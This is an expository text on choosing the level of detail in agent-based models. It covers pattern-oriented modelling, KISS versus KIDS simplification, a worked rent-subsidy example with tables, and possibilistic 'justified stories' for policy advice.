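Edmonds and colleagues also set a stricter test for prediction than the usual one of holding back some data. A model should pass several times on data that the modeller had no way of knowing. Only such data makes the test safe, because a modeller whose model does badly on held-back data can adjust the model and try again, or publish only the version that passed. If a useless model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a modeller who tries 20 independent useless versions has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass.

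A case from the Cévennes National Park in southern France shows how a change of purpose can change the detail a model needs. Farmers there played role-playing games, supported by an agent-based model, about pine trees spreading into their pastures. The games persuaded them to act together, and they asked to use the same model to work out a management plan. The model had worked well for discussion, but the modellers had to design a new version with a finer map for planning.

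Policy prediction belongs in two rows of the table, prediction and explanation. A government wants to know what will happen, but its own policy will change the conditions, so the model also needs the right mechanisms. Edmonds and colleagues recommend building a separate but related model for each purpose. A team could start with a detailed description and then approximate it with simpler models that are easier to understand. This costs more than building one model, and a small government department may not be able to afford it.

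According to the 2019 paper, authors who follow the ODD format often state their model's purpose too vaguely for readers to know how to judge it. The 2020 update of ODD partly addresses this with an instruction for modellers to list the patterns they will use to decide whether a model is good enough for its purpose.

### Using patterns to decide what to include

Knowing the purpose narrows the choice, but Sun and colleagues point out that a research question doesn't determine a specific level of detail. One method they recommend is pattern-oriented modelling, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005. The modeller lists several patterns that characterise the target system, preferably at different scales, and includes the processes needed to reproduce all of them. Such patterns include the fishbone shape of forest clearings in the Amazon and the S-shaped curve that often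 appears when a new technology spreads.

Each pattern rules out some versions of the model. Suppose a modeller has 1,000 versions, and each pattern eliminates 80 percent of those that are left. One pattern leaves 200 versions, and four leave about two. Edmonds, Grimm and colleagues say that reproducing three to five patterns together is usually much harder than reproducing one. The method works less well if the patterns overlap. For example, a model that gets the number of house moves right in every month will also get the yearly total right, so the total rules out no more versions.

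Sun and colleagues report that Grimm's team also claimed models are most useful at an intermediate level of detail, which the team called the Medawar zone. The idea is plausible, because a very simple model can't reproduce the patterns and nobody can analyse a very detailed one. But it is hard to test or apply, because Sun and colleagues know of no accepted way to measure how complicated an agent-based model is. The number of lines of code depends on the programming language, and counting parameters ignores what the program does with them. Without a measure, a modeller can't find the best level of detail in advance, and almost any successful model could be called intermediate afterwards.

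### Building in steps and in modules

In stepwise building, the modeller starts with a simple prototype, adds one process at a time and stops when additions no longer improve the results. Sun and colleagues also describe the reverse, starting with a detailed model and removing detail, which they compare to a series of lithographs in which Picasso gradually reduced a bull to its main structure. Starting with a detailed model can be easier if parts of the program already exist, or if no simple version behaves like the target.

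A modular program makes it easier both to add detail and to remove it, because its builders write each process as a separate unit that they can switch on or off, or reuse in another model. Sun's team warn against using statistics alone to decide which units to keep. Modellers who rely on a statistical test may drop a cause that made little difference in one data set, even though experts know it is real, and the model may then fail somewhere else.

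Sun and colleagues also warn about models that combine real data with stylised rules of behaviour. A modeller developing a theory may not need the data, and the stylised rules may spoil predictions meant to guide policy. They would prefer modellers to build either simple theoretical models or thoroughly empirical ones.

This warning applies to the Yaffo simulation, which combined a record of every house with attitudes that Benenson had to rate from indirect evidence. The redshank model of Cardiff Bay is an exception, since it made a good prediction from a similar mixture. Ecologists had independent reasons to accept its rule that birds maximise their fitness. A mixture of data and stylised behaviour therefore seems risky mainly when nobody has tested the behaviour separately.

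### A housing subsidy under each procedure

Suppose a city offers a rent subsidy to 1,000 poor households if they move to a district with more jobs. In the first year, 400 apply and 200 move. The council wants to know how many would move if it banned landlords from refusing tenants who receive the subsidy.

The simplest version of the model assumes that 20 percent of households apply, a figure taken from another city, and that all applicants find a home. Housing officers have noticed that a local advice centre has doubled the number of applications and that landlords turn away half the applicants, but this version includes neither effect. The city also has a street map. One modeller suspects that households prefer to live near people like themselves but has no local evidence.

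| Version | Applications | Moves | Moves after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| With the advice centre | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| With refusals | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| With both | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Observed | 400 | 200 | not yet known |

A KISS modeller who looks only at the number of moves will fall into the trap that Edmonds and Gershenson described. The modeller will stop at the simplest version, because it matches that number perfectly and adding either the advice centre or the refusals makes the match worse, and will then advise the council that a ban would achieve nothing.

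A KIDS modeller starts with the advice centre, the refusals and the street map, because there is evidence for all three. Removing either the advice centre or the refusals spoils the match, so both stay. If removing the map doesn't change the number of moves, the modeller can leave it out. The preference for similar neighbours never enters the model. But KIDS doesn't guarantee the right answer either. If the modeller removed the advice centre and the refusals together, the number of moves would stay at 200, and the simplification would look justified.

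A pattern-oriented modeller checks each version against two patterns, applications and moves, and only the version with both processes matches them. The map is unnecessary unless one of the patterns concerns where people go, such as the number of moves to each street.

With a modular program, the modeller can switch the advice centre, the refusals and the map on or off separately and run all eight combinations. The results show that two quite different explanations fit the number of moves, but not which is right. Ten modules would have 1,024 combinations, each of which might need many runs.

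| Procedure | Keeps | Drops or never adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start simple, check moves | the borrowed application rate | advice centre, refusals, map, similar neighbours |
| Start from evidence, remove one part at a time | advice centre, refusals | map, similar neighbours |
| Match applications and moves | advice centre, refusals | map, similar neighbours |
| Run every combination, check moves | undecided between neither process and both | similar neighbours |

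The two effects cancel exactly only because of the numbers in the example, but in real data, noise could easily hide a partial cancellation. The record of applications matters more here than the choice of slogan, because a KISS modeller who checked it would see that the simplest version predicts 200 applications instead of 400, and would keep adding detail.

The council's question matters too. If the council asked whether the subsidy would push up rents, all four versions would be useless, because none of them lets landlords change the rent.

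### Stories and possibilities instead of predictions

Some modellers think such a model should give the council "justified stories" instead of a prediction of 400 moves. These are plausible accounts of how a policy could turn out, together with the evidence and assumptions behind them. In one story, the ban doubles the number of moves because the advice centre keeps finding applicants. In another, the centre loses its funding in the same year, applications fall by half and the number of moves stays at 200. The council learns that the ban's success depends on the advice centre, which it would not have learned from a single number.

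Edmonds and ní Aodha propose something similar, which they call reflexive possibilistic modelling. Modellers would use simulations to identify some of the ways a policy could go wrong or right, and so widen the range of possibilities officials consider. Edmonds and Gershenson would not attach a probability to each outcome, because a new kind of process can develop in a complex system, and probabilities calculated without it may be meaningless or misleading.

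This is hard to reconcile with a common official view of how to make policy. Edmonds and ní Aodha cite the example of the UK government's Magenta Book, a guide to evaluating policies. In their summary, officials choose indicators of success, describe the options precisely, compare the predicted costs and benefits, and try the best option. Officials who follow these steps need a prediction for every option, which a set of stories doesn't provide.

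Officials also object, fairly, that a flexible model can produce a story for almost any outcome, and that a story about what could happen is hard to prove wrong. If the council hears that the ban may double the number of moves or may have no effect, it still has to decide whether to introduce the ban.

Modellers can meet part of this objection by stating in advance what they don't expect to happen. Edmonds and colleagues count such a statement as a prediction if people can check it unambiguously later. In the housing example, the modellers could state that more than 200 households will move if the council introduces the ban and the advice centre stays open. If the number stayed at 200, they would know they had misunderstood either the landlords or the applicants.
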